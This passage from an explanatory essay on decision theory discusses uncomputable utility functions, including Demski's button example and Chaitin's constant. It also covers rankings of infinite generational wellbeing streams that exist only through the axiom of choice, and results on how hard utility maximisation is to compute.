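Each row takes only simple arithmetic, but the function on whole worlds that would justify these values isn't computable. Demski adds that an agent with a choice would press the button immediately, since that is worth 10 for certain.

He finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, perhaps even in their neurons. If he is right, a neuroscientist who looked for a table of outcomes in Ruth's brain would be looking for the wrong thing, but might still find something that rises when the forecast improves.

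A critical review printed below the post questions how far the method extends. Suppose a computer picks a program at random by flipping coins, and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite series of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program stops. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no algorithm can calculate it to arbitrary precision. The situation is worth 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which can't be calculated to arbitrary precision either. Running programs lets us raise a lower bound on Ω, but we never know how far below Ω the bound is.

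The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions at all, given how much remains unknown about the computable ones. He or she agrees with Demski that it is a mistake to tie an agent's values to one physical theory, which the agent may later abandon, but objects that Demski doesn't say what language the propositions are in or how the propositions' values change with new evidence. The reviewer mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism as another approach, which keeps a utility function and changes how the agent takes expectations.

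Demski's fuller proposal relies on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent can then hold an estimate of Ω and revise it, as long as no simple betting strategy could exploit its estimates without limit. The estimates may never become correct, however. Demski admits that in a harder version of the problem, where waiting has a benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would press it one day. In a later comment he writes that he had combined three separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration, and that the function on worlds could exist without the agent computing it.

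The reviewer's example refutes the idea that valuing propositions makes every uncomputable utility function manageable. It does not refute Demski's more modest point, because in the first version of the button case the agent's values are easy to compute even though no computable function on worlds underlies them.

### Rankings that nobody can describe

A weaker condition than computability is that the ranking can be explicitly described, whether or not an algorithm could apply it. Some rankings that provably exist fail even this condition. The best-known examples concern what is better for an endless series of generations.

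A stream is an endless list of numbers, one for each generation's wellbeing. Two principles for comparing streams seem hard to reject. Anonymity is the principle that two streams are equally good if they differ only in that two generations have swapped places. Strong Pareto is the principle that one stream is better than another if it gives some generation more and none less. Together they imply that one stream is better than another if we can rearrange finitely many of its generations so that at least one does better than in the other stream and none does worse. This rule, the Suppes–Sen principle, is completely explicit but leaves most pairs of streams unranked.

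Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both principles. His proof extends an incomplete ranking like this one to every pair. It uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function represents any such ranking, even if each generation's life is either good (1) or bad (0). Their argument resembles Debreu's. They list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and pair the first with generation 1, the second with generation 2 and so on. For each number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the stream in which exactly the generations with fractions below r have good lives, and let B(r) be the same stream with one more good life. By the Pareto principle, B(r) is better than A(r). If s is larger than r,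 infinitely many generations have good lives in A(s) but not in A(r), because their fractions lie between r and s. Anonymity lets us move the extra good life in B(r) to one of these generations without changing the stream's rank, and A(s) is better than the resulting stream by the Pareto principle. A utility function would therefore need a separate gap between the values of A(r) and B(r) for every r, but the number line cannot hold uncountably many gaps that don't overlap.

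Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe a complete ranking, and William Zame and Luc Lauwers confirmed it by different methods. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi 2020) sets out both results. Zame showed that if such a ranking exists, so does a set of points with no well-defined size. Lauwers showed that the ranking also implies a non-Ramsey collection. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. Mathematicians can't prove that either object exists from the usual axioms of set theory without some form of the axiom of choice. An explicit ranking that provably satisfied the principles without that axiom would provide such a proof, so there can't be one.

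Dubey and Laguzzi add that the rankings require strictly more of the axiom of choice than either object does. They also show that any such ranking that is regular in a certain topological sense must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. A cleverer explicit rule therefore could not remove the coarseness of the Suppes–Sen principle. Weakening the Pareto principle doesn't necessarily help, since Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, obtained the same two negative results with a weaker version.

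Having a utility function is different from having an explicit description. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show this in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* by replacing anonymity with strong equity. Under strong equity, a change is an improvement if a worse-off generation gains, a better-off one loses but stays better off, and nothing else changes, however large the loss.

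| Principles | Possible levels of wellbeing | Real-valued utility function | Explicit ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong equity and strong Pareto | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | No | Yes |
| Strong equity alone | All whole numbers, including negative ones | Yes | No |
| Strong equity alone | All numbers from 0 to 1 | No | No |

The explicit ranking in the first row compares two streams by finding the first generation that is at level 0 in only one of them. The stream in which that generation isn't at 0 is better. If there is no such generation, we do the same for level 1 or below, then 2 or below, and so on. For example, 3, 1, 5, 5, 5, … is better than 3, 0, 9, 5, 5, …, as strong equity requires, because the second generation is at 0 only in the second stream.

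This rule is definite, but no algorithm can apply it in every case. If neither stream has had a 0 so far, a later generation may still have one and reverse the verdict, as a late press of the button does. The rule also violates anonymity, because when two generations could break a tie, the earlier one does.

The proof that the function in the second row exists also uses the axiom of choice. This resolves the apparent paradox that anyone who could describe the function would have described a ranking. The function is perhaps the purest case of a utility function that no mind represents. It exists by the ordinary standards of mathematics and satisfies a principle of justice that some people hold, but nobody could specify it explicitly.

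Anyone who thinks betterness is complete, anonymous and Paretian for endless streams must therefore accept that it has no real-valued utility function and that nobody will ever write down the ranking. That may be a reason to give up completeness. Economists more often give up anonymity and count later generations for slightly less, which yields a utility function that is easy to compute as long as wellbeing has an upper and a lower limit. But ease of computation is no evidence that a ranking is correct, unless we already think people must be able to work out what is better.

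### Functions that take too long to maximise

Most practical problems have finitely many options, so an algorithm for finding the best one exists, but it may take too long to run. Suppose Ruth is packing for the beach and has 40 things she could take, not all of which will fit in her bag. She can easily say how good any selection would be. But there are about 1.1 trillion selections, and when the value of one item depends on which others she takes, there may be no way to find the best selection that is much faster than trying a large share of them.

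Finding a model that fits someone's choices can be hard too. We can easily check whether a finite set of choices between pairs of options fits a single ranking by looking for circles. But suppose Ruth switches between several rankings, and we want to find the fewest rankings that would explain her choices. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) reports proofs by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester and by Thomas Demuynck that this problem is NP-complete. We could quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. By contrast, a fast algorithm can determine whether someone's choices fit a particular model of bias towards the status quo.

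In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman tested the inference that real shoppers can't be maximising utility because doing so is too hard. They proved that whenever a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise, meaning that the time required grows only moderately with the size of the problem. No such record could therefore show that a shopper is solving a problem too hard for her. A constructivist about utility can welcome this result, because she accepts any function that fits the purchases. The result is less help to a realist, who needs the function that Ruth's desires actually follow to be manageable, because the proof guarantees only that some function fitting Ruth's recorded purchases is.

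Modibo Camara reaches a different conclusion about risk in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. He considers people who face many decisions at once, and requires that their choices remain feasible to compute as the number of decisions grows. Suppose Ruth can accept or refuse each of 50 bets and cares only about her total winnings. To maximise expected utility, she might have to compare more than a quadrillion combinations. Camara proves, assuming a standard conjecture about which problems are hard to compute, that if her choices are both feasible and consistent with expected utility, she must choose as if she had divided the bets into groups and decided each group separately (choice bracketing).

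The two results differ because Echenique, Golovin and Wierman can choose the function after seeing a finite record, while Camara requires a method that works for every set of options, however large. His requirement rules out many utility functions that satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including some in which the value of one win depends on how many others there are, because nobody could reliably act on them.

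Camara also showed that a person with such a function may do better, as measured by that function, if she uses rules of thumb that violate the axioms. Her choices would then have no expected utility representation, but a realist could say that she really has the function and is getting as close as she can to its maximum.
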